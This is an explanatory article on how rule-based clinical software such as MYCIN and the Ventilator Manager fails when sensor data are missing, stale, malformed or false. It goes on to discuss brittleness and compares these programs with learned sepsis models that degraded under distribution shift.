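# How rule-based clinical software fails when its sensor data are missing, malformed or false

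## From sensor to advice: how the software works and what it assumes

Rule-based clinical software turns measurements of a patient into advice, alarms or treatment by applying if-then rules that people have written. Researchers built the best-known early examples in the 1970s, including MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, and the Ventilator Manager, which interpreted data from patients on breathing machines. Bedside alarms and devices that adjust treatment automatically still use rules of this kind. The software has no information about the patient beyond the data it receives. When a reading is missing, old, garbled or wrong, the software applies its rules to whatever data it has, and the output may look exactly like sound advice.

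### Rules, thresholds and chains

A rule has two halves, a premise that states a condition and an action that follows if the condition holds. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN team's own account, gives the general form as "if A and B, then C". It also separates the store of rules (the knowledge base) from the part of the program that applies them (the inference engine). The condition is often a threshold, a fixed number that turns a continuous measurement into a yes or a no. Here is an invented rule, which will serve as the test case below:

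*If oxygen saturation is below 88%, raise inspired oxygen by 10 percentage points.*

Oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen. Inspired oxygen is the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes, about 21% in room air. The premise is true at a saturation of 87% and false at 88%, and the rule treats 87% and 60% the same.

Rules can also form chains, in which the conclusion of one supplies the premise of another. The invented rule could be split in two: if saturation is below 88%, conclude that the patient is short of oxygen (Rule 1), and if the patient is short of oxygen, raise inspired oxygen by 10 points (Rule 2). In forward chaining, the program starts from the data. Given a reading of 85%, it applies Rule 1 to conclude that the patient is short of oxygen, then applies Rule 2 to raise the oxygen. In backward chaining, the program starts from a goal,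 in this case deciding whether to raise the oxygen. Only Rule 2 is relevant to that goal, and it requires knowing whether the patient is short of oxygen. Rule 1 can determine this, but it needs a saturation value. No rule supplies one, so the program prompts the user for it.

The logic is the same in both directions, but missing data affect them differently. A backward-chaining system asks the user for the missing value, and the user may answer "unknown". Van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that MYCIN ignored a rule if the user could not supply what it needed. A forward-chaining system does not ask. If the reading never arrives, Rule 1 never fires, and the user sees no output whether the patient is well or the sensor has come off. Forward chaining nevertheless suits intensive care better. Fagan, Shortliffe and Buchanan (1980) explain in *Computer-Based Medical Decision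 Making* that measurements arrive there a few at a time and staff cannot keep stopping to answer questions.

### The path of a measurement

A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, estimates blood oxygen saturation from light. It shines red and infrared light through the skin, and a detector on the far side measures what comes through. Hemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs more infrared light, while hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red, so the ratio of red to infrared absorption changes with saturation. *How Should Oxygen Supplementation Be Guided by Pulse Oximetry in Children* gives typical conversions of 0.5 to roughly 100% saturation, 1.0 to roughly 82%, and 2.0 to 0%. If the relationship is linear between the first two values, a change of less than 0.03 in the ratio shifts the result by one percentage point, so a slight optical disturbance can move a reading across a threshold.

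Each manufacturer bases the conversion on a fixed curve fitted to data from healthy, non-smoking volunteers, according to *Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Finger Choice on Accuracy of Oxygen Saturation*. *Oxygen in the neonatal ICU* notes that manufacturers extrapolate below 80% saturation. This first step therefore assumes that the patient's finger affects light as the volunteers' fingers did, and that nothing unusual interferes with the light. Nonin's *OEM III Module Specification and Technical Information* (2007), written for companies that build this oximeter module into their own equipment, lists many things that can make these assumptions false, including movement, bright ambient light, a blood pressure cuff that restricts flow, nail polish, dyes in the blood and a badly applied sensor. The part of a signal that comes from movement, interference or equipment, rather than from the body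 function of interest, is called *artifact*.

The Nonin module then digitizes the readings and, in its simplest format, sends three bytes every second, one each for status, pulse and saturation. The saturation has seven binary digits, enough for any whole number from 0 to 127. Real saturations stop at 100, and the module uses 127 to mean that it has no reading. (Pulse rate has nine binary digits, and 511 means no reading.) This works if the receiving program uses the same convention. For a finger clip on a still adult, Nonin states an accuracy of 2 points between 70 and 100%, but a footnote says this covers approximately 68% of measurements. Roughly one reading in three may be off by more than 2 points, which matters when a rule treats 87 and 88 as different states of the patient.

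Filtering then smooths out the beat-to-beat jitter but delays the output. Nonin gives the example of saturation falling by 0.75 points per second at a pulse of 75. An average over four heartbeats lags by 1.5 seconds and an average over eight by 3 seconds, so the output is about 1 or 2 points too high during the fall. Many oximeters average over 8 seconds by default. *Oxygen in the neonatal ICU* notes that a longer window may hide a dangerous dip, while a shorter one may bring more alarms. Either way, the filter assumes that the patient changes slowly compared with the window. Clinicians also use the shape of the pulse wave to tell artifact from true signal, as *Pulse oximetry* notes, but the three-byte format contains no wave, so a rule that receives only the number lacks that evidence.

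The program receives the reading and stores it until a rule uses it. The software assumes that the reading still reflects the patient's condition and belongs to the right patient. Bluetooth SIG (2022), the industry body behind the Bluetooth radio link, publishes a standard for oximeters that gives live readings no timestamp because devices are meant to send them immediately. The standard also defines warning flags for questionable readings, invalid readings, and test or demonstration data, but support for these flags is optional. The receiving program must therefore record when each reading arrives, and it may be unable to distinguish demonstration data from a patient's readings.

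The last two steps are the rule, which depends on the number meaning what the rule's author had in mind, and the advice or action, which depends on somebody or something carrying it out. Staff may not follow the advice. Fagan, Kunz and colleagues report in *Extensions to the Rule-Based Formalism for a Monitoring Task* that staff sometimes delayed trials of breathing without the ventilator because they worried about disturbing the patient in the next bed. A program that treated its suggestion as the actual treatment would have misinterpreted all later data.

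### Who supplies the data, and who acts

In a consultation program, clinicians type in the data and act on the advice. MYCIN took this form partly for convenience. Its developers had first considered a program that would check prescriptions against records on three separate Stanford computers, and typed entry spared them the work of linking the three. It also meant that a person saw the data before the rules used them, and someone who sees an impossible reading such as 127% will probably not type it in.

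Monitoring programs take data from sensors and give warnings or suggestions that staff act on. The Ventilator Manager received readings automatically every two or ten minutes, so the software had to do any filtering of bad values.

Bedside protocols draw on both sources and recommend a specific change, which staff make or refuse. *VentPlan* (Rutledge, Thomsen and colleagues, 1991) described an adviser of this type for ventilator settings. It combined clinical observations, monitored data and blood-gas analyses, but it reasoned with a physiological model, so it is a better example of this arrangement than of rule-based reasoning. Combining sources adds a hazard, because a single recommendation may rest on both a current sensor reading and a blood test taken hours earlier.

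The last group is devices that interpret or treat by themselves. An automatic defibrillator, for instance, classifies a heart rhythm before it permits a shock. Engineers call a system closed-loop when its software changes treatment based on sensor data and no person approves each change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines such a device as a system of sensors, actuators and control algorithms that adjusts a physiologic variable automatically. The invented oxygen rule could be used word for word in any of the four kinds of software, but the system around it determines whether a bad reading produces a puzzling printout or changes a ventilator setting.

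In the United States, the source of the data also affects whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device. The software is not regulated as one if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the first, that the software must not be intended to process a signal or pattern from a signal acquisition system. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) quotes the revised guidance as tying that term to "continuous, near-continuous, or otherwise streaming measurement". On that reading, the oxygen rule would be regulated as a device if it took its data from a live oximeter. If someone typed in a single value instead, it would probably meet the first criterion but would still have to meet the other three.

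### The design envelope

A program's *design envelope* is the range of inputs, patients and circumstances it was built and tested for. Part of it may be written down. For example, each rule in the Ventilator Manager listed the kinds of breathing support it applied to, and Nonin states its module's accuracy only from 70% upward, although the module displays values down to zero. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* names several factors that design and testing depend on, including the patient population, the environment of use, the users' training and the sensor's properties.

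The invented rule also depends on an envelope of conditions, none of which appear in its text. Its author presumably assumed an adult on a ventilator, a well-placed sensor, a fresh reading in percent, and an oxygen setting of 90% or lower, because the rule adds ten points and would raise a setting of 95% to an impossible 105%.

### Ways out of the envelope

Suppose a naive program reads the latest stored oxygen saturation once a minute and, if it meets the rule's condition, adds ten percentage points to the ventilator's oxygen setting. The program does nothing else. The patients and episodes that follow are invented, but the codes are real where the text names the equipment or standard they come from.

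A *missing value* is a measurement that a rule needs but the program does not have, for example because the clip has slipped off the finger. What the program does next depends on how the equipment reports a missing value. Nonin's module sends 127. The Bluetooth standard prescribes NaN ("not a number"), a special value that makes every greater-than or less-than test false, as Microsoft's *Not a Number (NAN) Items* explains. Negating a test reverses that result, so with NaN "x is less than y" is false but "it is not the case that x is at least y" is true, as *Floating-point comparison operators*, a clause from a programming-language standard, warns. Other equipment uses zeros. According to *RS-232 Serial Data*, an appendix to an incubator manual, the oxygen fields read 0 when the oxygen module is not installed, and a designer might well fill an empty saturation field the same way.

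| What stands in for the reading | Rule as worded | Naive program |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | "below 88%" is false | does nothing |
| NaN | "below 88%" is false | does nothing |
| NaN | "not at least 88%" is true | raises oxygen |
| 0 | "below 88%" is true | raises oxygen |

The two wordings mean the same thing to a clinician. The patient and the medical knowledge are the same in every row, but only half of the rows end in treatment.

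A *stale value* was true when taken but may no longer describe the patient. The sensor itself can produce one. In one mode, the Nonin module repeats its last good reading for ten seconds after it loses the pulse, with a warning flag that a carelessly written program may not read. Once stored, a reading can be used indefinitely. If the last reading before the cable came out was 85, the naive program reads 85 every minute and raises the oxygen each time, from 30% to 100% in seven steps, even if the patient recovered after the first. If the last reading was 96, the program will do nothing even if the patient's oxygen saturation falls to 70.

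A *malformed value* is one that arrives in a format, code, unit or number encoding the program does not expect. *Real-Time Data Output*, from the manual of another oximeter, shows three dashes in place of a number. Depending on how the programmer wrote the conversion, the naive program either halts on the dashes or turns them into zero and gives more oxygen. It also gives more oxygen when a healthy saturation arrives as the fraction 0.97, because 0.97 is below 88. If the program reads the Bluetooth code for NaN ("not a number") as an ordinary integer, it gets 2047, which is not below 88, and leaves the oxygen unchanged.

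An *impossible value* is a number that no living patient could produce, such as a saturation of 140% or minus 4%. The rule has only two outcomes and no way to reject a reading, so a reading of minus 4 leads to more oxygen and a reading of 140 leads to none. The categories overlap in practice. For example, Nonin's 127 is a missing value to a program that recognizes it as a code, but an impossible value to one that reads it as a saturation of 127%.

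A *plausible false reading* is wrong but falls inside the credible range, so the error can't be detected from that number alone. Nonin acknowledges that its software may in some circumstances interpret motion as good pulse quality. If a patient whose true saturation is 97% shivers, the module might report 84%, and the naive program would raise the oxygen unnecessarily. In the opposite error, a patient whose true saturation is 85% gets a reading of 92%, and the program leaves the oxygen unchanged. Doctors call this undetected low saturation occult hypoxemia, and *Rationale and limitations of the SpO2/FiO2 as a possible substitute for PaO2/FiO2* points to skin color as a factor.

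Finally, the reading may be correct, but the rule's author may not have foreseen the patient or situation. Suppose a preterm infant's saturation is accurately measured at 86%, and the program raises the oxygen setting by ten points, as it would for an adult. Too much oxygen can injure such infants, and *Oxygen in the neonatal ICU* notes that above 90% a small rise in saturation may go with a large rise in the pressure of oxygen in the blood. No rule lowers the setting, so the extra oxygen stays on after the infant has recovered. Or suppose an adult's breathing hose has come off, and the patient's saturation really is 80%. The program keeps sending oxygen-enriched gas into the room, and none of it reaches the patient. A plausibility check, which screens values before any clinical rule uses them, would correctly pass both readings because they are accurate.

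## What brittleness means, and whether it is peculiar to rules

The oxygen rule fails with the preterm infant and the disconnected hose even though every number it receives is right. It fails with a slipped finger clip because the number is wrong. Both are cases of *brittleness*, in which a program's performance drops sharply just outside the conditions it was designed for and the program gives no sign that it has left them. The sharp drop and the lack of warning can each occur without the other. A program may halt with an error message at the edge of its range, or it may get slowly worse without warning.

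### How the idea took shape

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) called expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge, brittle. He wrote that they are "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and usually don't detect their own limitations. His second point describes failure without warning. His first is about the labor of extending a program, which differs from a steep loss of performance, since a program could be very hard to extend and still get worse only gradually at the edges of its intended scope.

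In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described the limit of a program's competence more clearly. They quoted McCarthy's passage but emphasized what happens when software meets a problem its builders did not foresee. They argued that people in that position fall back on more general knowledge, and do so reluctantly because it is less powerful. Their comparison implies that a doctor outside her specialty gets worse in stages, since she has weaker but still usable knowledge at each one, while a program that holds only specialist rules has nothing more general to fall back on.

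Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form programs could use, which he and R. V. Guha described in a 1990 book. Davies (1999), summarizing the book, reports their complaint that programs look cleverer than they are and cannot detect when a problem is beyond their scope. When a program performs well on problems within its scope, users come to expect more from it on other problems than it can deliver.

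These writers argued from examples, which can show that a system fails without warning. To show that its performance also drops steeply, one has to measure it on both sides of the limit of what the system can handle. The measurements described below come from learned models, which is a little awkward for the view that brittleness is peculiar to rules.

### What brittleness is not

A program can also be wrong under the conditions it was designed for. McCarthy reports that MYCIN, used as intended, scored about as well as experts in bacterial diseases, and experts make mistakes. Testing measures this ordinary inaccuracy as an error rate. A doctor who knows the rate can allow for it when the program is used under those conditions, but the rate doesn't help when the program is used outside them.

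Brittleness also differs from a gap in medical knowledge. A brittle program has no access to knowledge that an ordinary clinician would apply without effort. McCarthy's example of a gap is Legionnaires' disease. Researchers came to understand its bacteria only after MYCIN was finished, and until then a human specialist could not have supplied the missing rule either.

Sensitivity at a cut-off is easier to confuse with brittleness, because the output does change abruptly. Suppose a rule recommends treatment when systolic blood pressure is above 120. A patient at 121 gets a recommendation and a patient at 119 doesn't, but the two hardly differ, and either answer would be about equally good for both. Now suppose the cuff's connector fails and the program stores 0. The rule recommends no treatment, just as it did at 119, but the patient's pressure may be 190, and the recommendation is now a bad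 one. Brittleness is therefore better judged by how much worse off the patient is than by whether the output changes.

### Knowledge and input

A rule-based program can fail because its rules do not cover the case, even though the data are correct (brittleness of knowledge), or because the data do not describe the patient, even though the rules would serve that patient well (brittleness of input). *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) retells two examples from Lenat and Guha's book, one of each kind. Neither example names a real program, and both read as illustrations rather than reports of actual events.

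A program for diagnosing skin disease is given a description of a 1969 Chevrolet. The user reports reddish-brown spots on the body, and the program diagnoses measles. Every answer is accurate, but the rules do not apply to cars. Another program approves a car loan for an applicant listed as eighteen years old with twenty years in the same job. The lending rule may be sensible, and the contradiction is probably due to a typing error.

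Panton and colleagues blame brittleness mainly on a lack of common sense, meaning the general knowledge that everyone assumes everyone else has. This seems right for the loan, because anyone who knows that children don't hold jobs can see the contradiction. It fits less well with their medical example, in which a transcriptionist swaps a patient's weight and age, and the patient gets a dangerous dose. If a hypothetical drug is given at 10 milligrams per kilogram, a six-year-old who weighs 20 kilograms should get 200 milligrams. With the fields swapped, the record shows a twenty-year-old who weighs 6 kilograms, and the dose comes out at 60 milligrams. Common sense would catch that error. But an eighty-year-old who weighs 50 kilograms becomes a fifty-year-old who weighs 80, and the dose rises from 500 to 800 milligrams. Nothing in that record is odd, so even a program with common sense would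 accept it, as would a person who had only the record to go on.

Common sense remedies much of the brittleness of knowledge but only part of the brittleness of input, because it can expose bad input only when that input contradicts something.

### McCarthy's cholera patient

The best-known medical example of brittleness concerns missing medical knowledge. MYCIN was a program that advised on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. If a user enters that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, McCarthy writes, the program will recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria. But in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that while the antibiotic works, damage to the intestines makes the patient lose fluids, which is likely to be fatal. He uses the example to show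 the program's limits, and no patient was involved.

MYCIN could not have reasoned about fluid loss because it had no way to represent it. McCarthy lists what the program could represent: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The list does not include illness or death. MYCIN's rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient afterwards. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of treatment, but only for the diseases they had in mind.

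McCarthy answers his own example by saying that the physician will presumably know the diarrhea needs treatment and will look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thinks MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense as long as its user has some and understands the program's limits. Experts he consulted disagreed about whether doctors could have used MYCIN on their own computers. Some thought it would be fine if somebody kept its knowledge current, and others thought it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots.

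His reply works for cholera, but it relies on the doctor knowing something the program does not, and the doctor often has no such knowledge when a sensor is at fault. A doctor who reads a false saturation of 92% on the same monitor that feeds the program has no independent reason to doubt it, and in a closed loop no doctor reviews the change. How often clinicians catch such errors is a separate, empirical question.

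MYCIN gave no warning about cholera because the case fitted its vocabulary, and the same reason applies to sensor data. The program had a slot for the organism and a slot for the site, both entries were legal, and the rules ran as usual. By contrast, McCarthy mentions that MYCIN replies "unrecognized response" when given a bacterium it has no entry for. The program stopped there because the bacterium did not fit its vocabulary.

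Sensor data behave the same way. Three dashes in a numeric field are like the unknown bacterium, and a program may well halt on them. A zero, or an 84 produced by shivering, is like cholera, because it is a legal entry and the rules run on it as usual. As a rough guide, silent failure is likely wherever a bad value has the same form as a good one. A programmer who converts dashes to zeros to stop the program crashing therefore makes a noisy failure silent.

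The same repair does not work for both problems, however. A check on incoming values can reject the zero without any change to the oxygen rule, but no such check would have helped the cholera patient, because the entry was true.

### Are rules brittle by nature?

There is a simple argument that rules are especially brittle. A rule tests only the conditions written into it, which do not include the assumptions that make the rule valid. When those assumptions fail, the rule fires wrongly and without warning.

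The first premise is nearly true by definition. If anything, it overstates what a rule can do, because the program, as McCarthy describes it, matches rules against its database, not the patient. A rule about oxygen saturation tests whatever number the program has stored under that label. Even a rule that included every relevant fact about the patient could still fail on bad input.

The conclusion should also cover rules that fail by not firing, as the oxygen rule does when it receives 127. This failure is harder to spot than a wrong recommendation because there is nothing on the screen to question.

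Most of the dispute is over the second premise. The obvious objection is that a programmer can write the scope into the rule, as some programs of the 1970s did. Cyc has a general device for this, the microtheory, a set of statements that share background assumptions. Panton and colleagues describe a microtheory for normal physical conditions, which contains statements such as "Fluorine is a gas". The assumption that temperature and pressure are in the normal range for the Earth's surface is stated once for the whole set. A bedside program could do the same, with a set of oxygen rules headed "adult, on a ventilator, sensor attached, reading less than ten seconds old".

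So the premise is false as a claim about rules in general. Many rules omit their conditions, but only because people wrote them that way. A weaker claim does hold, though, because a program needs more data to check whether a written condition is met. Checking "sensor attached" requires a signal from the sensor, and checking "reading less than ten seconds old" requires a clock and a recorded arrival time. Checking for a good pulse signal relies on the oximeter's own estimate of signal quality, which motion can make inaccurate. Each added condition removes one way to fail and introduces a smaller one. Some ways to fail will always remain, although they may well be few enough for practical purposes.

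How far a program's rules fall short depends on its task. Cyc's builders wanted a program that could cope with almost anything. Panton and colleagues recall that the team expected to encode at least a million facts, and Davies's summary of the 1990 book gives about ten million entries for the top layers alone. The manufacturer of a finger clip can list most of the things that disturb it, and a programmer can work through the list. Brittleness of input in such a narrow device is therefore a bounded engineering problem compared with the open-ended one that McCarthy and Lenat had in mind.

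Cyc also allows rules that usually hold but have exceptions. Its language has five truth values, including "default true" and "unknown", and new knowledge can override a default. But if a program assumes by default that the sensor is attached, and the only evidence against this would come through the sensor, nothing ever overrides the default.

### Whether overlapping conditions soften the edge

Another objection is that a program made of many rules need not be brittle, even though single rules are. Its outcome might depend on several overlapping conditions rather than on any one of them. The computer scientist John Holland pioneered a family of programs with roughly this structure. Frey and Slate, who built one, describe it as applying lists of condition-action rules in parallel to messages about which features are present.

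An invented example shows how much this can help. Replace the oxygen rule with a vote, so that the program raises the oxygen only if at least two of three conditions hold: saturation below 88%, pulse above 120, breathing rate above 30. Suppose that in a patient who is actually well, each condition has a 5% chance of being met falsely. If the errors are independent, the chance that two or more occur together is

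3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%, against 5% for the single rule. The edge is much softer.

However, the errors are not independent if saturation and pulse come from the same finger clip. In the worst case, whenever shivering spoils one reading, it spoils both. Two of the three conditions are then wrong at once, and the chance of a false vote is back to 5%. Voting also means that a patient whose saturation really is 80%, but whose pulse and breathing are still normal, gets no extra oxygen.

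Overlap therefore protects against faults that the conditions do not share. It does little to reduce brittleness of knowledge, because the rules in a program tend to share their authors' assumptions. For example, three rules written for adults will all be wrong for a preterm infant.

Frey and Slate's program also blurs the distinction between rule-based programs and programs that learn from data, on which the whole argument depends. Its rules pair a condition with an action, as hand-written rules do, but the program derived them from labeled examples, in a test with 20,000 patterns in 26 categories. If rules can come from data, brittleness may depend less on a program's form than on how its envelope was determined.

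### Whether learned models do better

A learned model is a program fitted to past examples. Developers choose the inputs and the type of model, and a fitting procedure sets the numerical weights that turn inputs into a prediction, so nobody writes a threshold for oxygen saturation. The model's envelope is roughly the range of data it was fitted to. A statistical difference between those data and the data it receives in use is usually called *distribution shift*.

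There is reason to expect learned models to be less brittle, since they can weigh dozens of inputs together and learn from gaps. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built models to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, from intensive-care records. When a measurement was missing, they carried the last value forward and gave the model two further inputs, a flag marking the gap and the time of the last recording. For patients with less than 24 hours of data, they filled the empty hours with zeros. The naive oxygen program would respond to a zero by raising the oxygen, but a model fitted to thousands of such records might learn that a zero usually marks an empty hour. The study did not measure how much the flags helped, and the advantage presumably lasts only as long as the hospital keeps recording gaps in the same way.

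Yang and colleagues studied how the performance of such models changes over time, using the records of about 50,000 patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each model predicted the onset of sepsis six hours ahead from up to 24 hours of data. The team fitted the models to patients from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on other patients from the same years and on all patients from three later periods. Some models received only six vital signs and the patient's age, to imitate a product by the company Dascena. Others received a much fuller record with laboratory results, medication and diagnoses, to imitate a product by Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. For each set of inputs, the team tried logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in sequence.

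Their measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Inputs and model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and age, recurrent network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
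| Vital signs and age, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |
| Full record, recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Full record, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Full record without diagnosis codes, recurrent network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Full record without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The performance of the recurrent network with the full record held steady for six years and then fell almost to chance. In October 2015 the hospital had switched its diagnosis codes from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Type 2 diabetes without complications, for instance, went from 250.00 to E11.9. The patients had the same diseases as before, but a model fitted only to the old codes could not use the new ones. When the team refitted the network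 without the codes, its AUC in the last period was 0.671 instead of 0.525.

This is input brittleness in a learned model, with a measured, steep drop in performance at the edge of its envelope. The new codes were correct, but they were malformed as input to the model. To a hospital clerk, only the notation had changed. People judge how far a case lies outside the envelope by its meaning, whereas the program's response depends on its encoding, which may be why the edge so often surprises people.

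Yang and colleagues call the code change a major cause of the decline in the models that used the full record. Their figures support this only for the recurrent network. Logistic regression lost 0.080 over the period with the codes and 0.082 without them, so something else caused its decline. It is also unclear why the same change harmed the network so much more.

Part of the remaining decline may come from changes in medical practice. The study counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered both antibiotics and microbiology samples, its criterion for suspected infection. Over the years the hospital took fewer samples early in a patient's stay. Screens for the resistant bacterium MRSA fell by 86%, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Because the recorded onset depended on when doctors ordered tests, what the models were predicting had changed.

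More inputs did not make these models safer. The recurrent network that used only vital signs lost just 0.016, since a heart rate means the same thing in 2019 as in 2008. But the team studied slow changes in records and did not simulate a detached sensor or a corrupted signal. A model that depends on six vital signs could be robust to new codes and still do badly when the oximeter slips. The models were also imitations built from published lists of inputs, so the results do not measure the performance of Epic's or Dascena's products. A hospital that refitted its model regularly might also avoid much of the loss.

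Evidence on models in actual use is more limited but supports the same conclusion. The University of Michigan's health system had switched off its sepsis model by April 2020 because of false alerts, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, which treats the case as one of distribution shift. The Michigan study called the case an extreme example. The vendor objected that the study had set the alert threshold too low, which would produce false alerts even without a shift. That dispute makes the case weaker evidence of brittleness than the Boston figures. Prisma Health in South Carolina, in a smaller study of 11,500 patients, reported a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients with the same algorithm, so a model that is useful in one hospital can evidently be a nuisance in another.

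The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a different weakness. The tool was no more accurate than a coin toss on data recorded before patients with sepsis had received treatments or medical tests. As the title suggests, the model may be picking up doctors' suspicions from what they order. If so, the presence of a test in the record is informative apart from its result, and a missing test is a reassuring sign. That works while doctors order tests as they used to, but a missing test no longer means the same thing in a hospital that cuts its early sampling, as the Boston one did.

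These are fairly small predictive models with fixed lists of inputs, so the results may not hold for large language models that read free text. They do show that brittleness is not peculiar to rules, though faults are easier to find in rules. A hand-written rule that tested for code 250.00 would also have failed in October 2015, and completely, because it would never have fired for a patient coded the new way. But a programmer who searched the rules for old codes would have found the fault in minutes. The recurrent network contained no such line, and Yang and colleagues traced its fault by removing the codes and refitting the model.

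## How the programs of the 1970s and 1980s treated doubtful data

The Stanford teams behind MYCIN, the Ventilator Manager (VM) and ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment program, published a good deal about how their hand-written rules worked, including what each program did with a value that was missing, old or wrong. The programs handled such values differently mainly because they received their data in different ways.

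### What MYCIN did with a typed answer

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes how MYCIN screened each answer a doctor typed. Every item of data had a property specifying the expected type of answer: yes or no, a number, a member of a list, or anything at all. If the answer did not fit, the program looked for a synonym in its dictionary, then tried to correct the spelling and printed its guess. If that failed, it displayed sample answers and asked again.

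These checks handled malformed values well but caught few impossible ones. When a property required a number, any number passed, so an age of 330 typed in place of 33 would have passed too.

If a doctor typed UNKNOWN for a laboratory finding, such as the identity of an organism, MYCIN tried to deduce the answer from its other rules. For matters of judgment, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried the rules first and asked the doctor only if they were inadequate. If the value was still unknown, MYCIN skipped the rule that needed it. Some early rules also had an "else" clause, a second conclusion that MYCIN drew only when it had established that the premise was false. If the premise was unknown, it drew neither conclusion.

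Negative conditions were trickier because MYCIN had more than one test for them. NOTSAME succeeded when the program had little or no evidence for a value, whereas THOUGHTNOT succeeded only when it had evidence against the value. An invented rule might recommend penicillin if the patient is not allergic to it. By Shortliffe's definitions, NOTSAME would succeed for a patient whose allergies were unknown, but THOUGHTNOT would require evidence that the patient was not allergic. A rule author who chose NOTSAME could therefore make the program recommend penicillin when the allergy answer was missing, much as the wording of the oxygen rule determines what it does with NaN.

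### Why a certainty factor does not detect a false measurement

MYCIN stored every value with a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1. A factor of +1 meant the value was known to be correct, −1 meant the evidence had effectively ruled it out, and 0 meant there was no evidence or the evidence for and against it balanced. Typed answers received a factor of 1 unless the doctor added a whole number between −10 and 10, which the program divided by ten. For example, it stored "ENTEROCOCCUS (8)" with a certainty of 0.8.

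Rules had certainty factors too. One of Shortliffe's examples concludes, with a factor of 0.8, that an organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae if it is gram-negative (a result of a dye test), rod-shaped and aerobic. In his example the three findings have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN took the lowest as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplied it by the rule's own factor:

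min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.48

Suppose that the laboratory has mixed up two slides and the organism is not gram-negative. The doctor has no reason to doubt the report and enters the stain result with a certainty of 1.0, which reflects the doctor's confidence in the report. The conclusion still comes out at 0.48.

A doctor who had doubts could have typed a 3 after the answer. The lowest certainty among the rule's conditions would then be 0.3, and the certainty of the conclusion would drop to 0.24. With a 2, the rule would not fire, because MYCIN required a certainty above 0.2 before it counted such a condition as true. Certainty factors therefore allowed MYCIN to account for doubts that somebody already had, but gave it no way to detect doubtful data itself.

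At least one of MYCIN's rules used contradictions in the data to eliminate possible bacteria rather than to raise doubts about the data. The rule starts with the bacteria usually associated with the place where the infection entered the body, and keeps those that match the organism's stain, shape and need for oxygen. If the stain result is wrong, the rule removes the bacterium that is actually present from the list and does not mark the stain result as doubtful.

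The doctor could correct an answer later by typing CHANGE and the number of the question, for example if the laboratory called back with a new result. But MYCIN could do little to track changes over time. *Other Representation Frameworks* describes it as oriented toward a "snapshot" of the patient at a fixed moment, and the only obvious way to use it in intensive care was to restart it every few minutes. Each restart could use updated data but lost the results of the previous consultation. A pulse that doubles between one reading and the next may well be an artifact, and a program that processes each reading separately cannot detect the jump.

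### How VM sorted its data

VM monitored patients on breathing machines after heart surgery at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The hospital's monitoring computers sent readings in batches of more than 30 measurements to VM, which ran on a machine at Stanford. Each patient produced about 5,000 values a day. No clinician could check that many by hand, so the designers used rules to check them.

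Fagan and colleagues list five steps that VM carried out on every new batch:

1. Sort the measurements into reasonable and spurious.
2. Work out which stage of treatment the patient is in.
3. If the stage has changed, adjust the ranges expected for later measurements.
4. Assess the patient's heart rate, circulation, breathing and oxygenation.
5. Compare the treatment with its long-term goals.

Once a rule had labeled a value spurious, the program treated it as unknown and excluded it from all further reasoning. Rules about breathing and circulation ran later, so they could use only values that had already passed a plausibility check.

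VM described measurements in words, each of which stood for a numerical limit or range.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IDEAL | the desired level or range |
| ACCEPTABLE | the range outside which staff should take corrective action |
| VERY UNACCEPTABLE | extremely out of range, as in severe low blood pressure |
| IMPOSSIBLE | outside what is physiologically possible |

VM changed the numeric limits behind terms such as "ideal" and "acceptable" with the stage of treatment. While the ventilator did all the work of breathing, VM treated an exhaled carbon dioxide reading of 30 to 35 as ideal, 28 to 42 as acceptable, below 22 as very low and above 50 as very high. When the patient came off the ventilator, the program raised the upper acceptable limit, because a patient breathing alone cannot clear as much of the gas. A reading of 44 might therefore be a problem at one stage and ordinary at the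 next, although the wording of the rule that tested it stayed the same. The program thus included part of its design envelope, namely the stage at which each limit applied.

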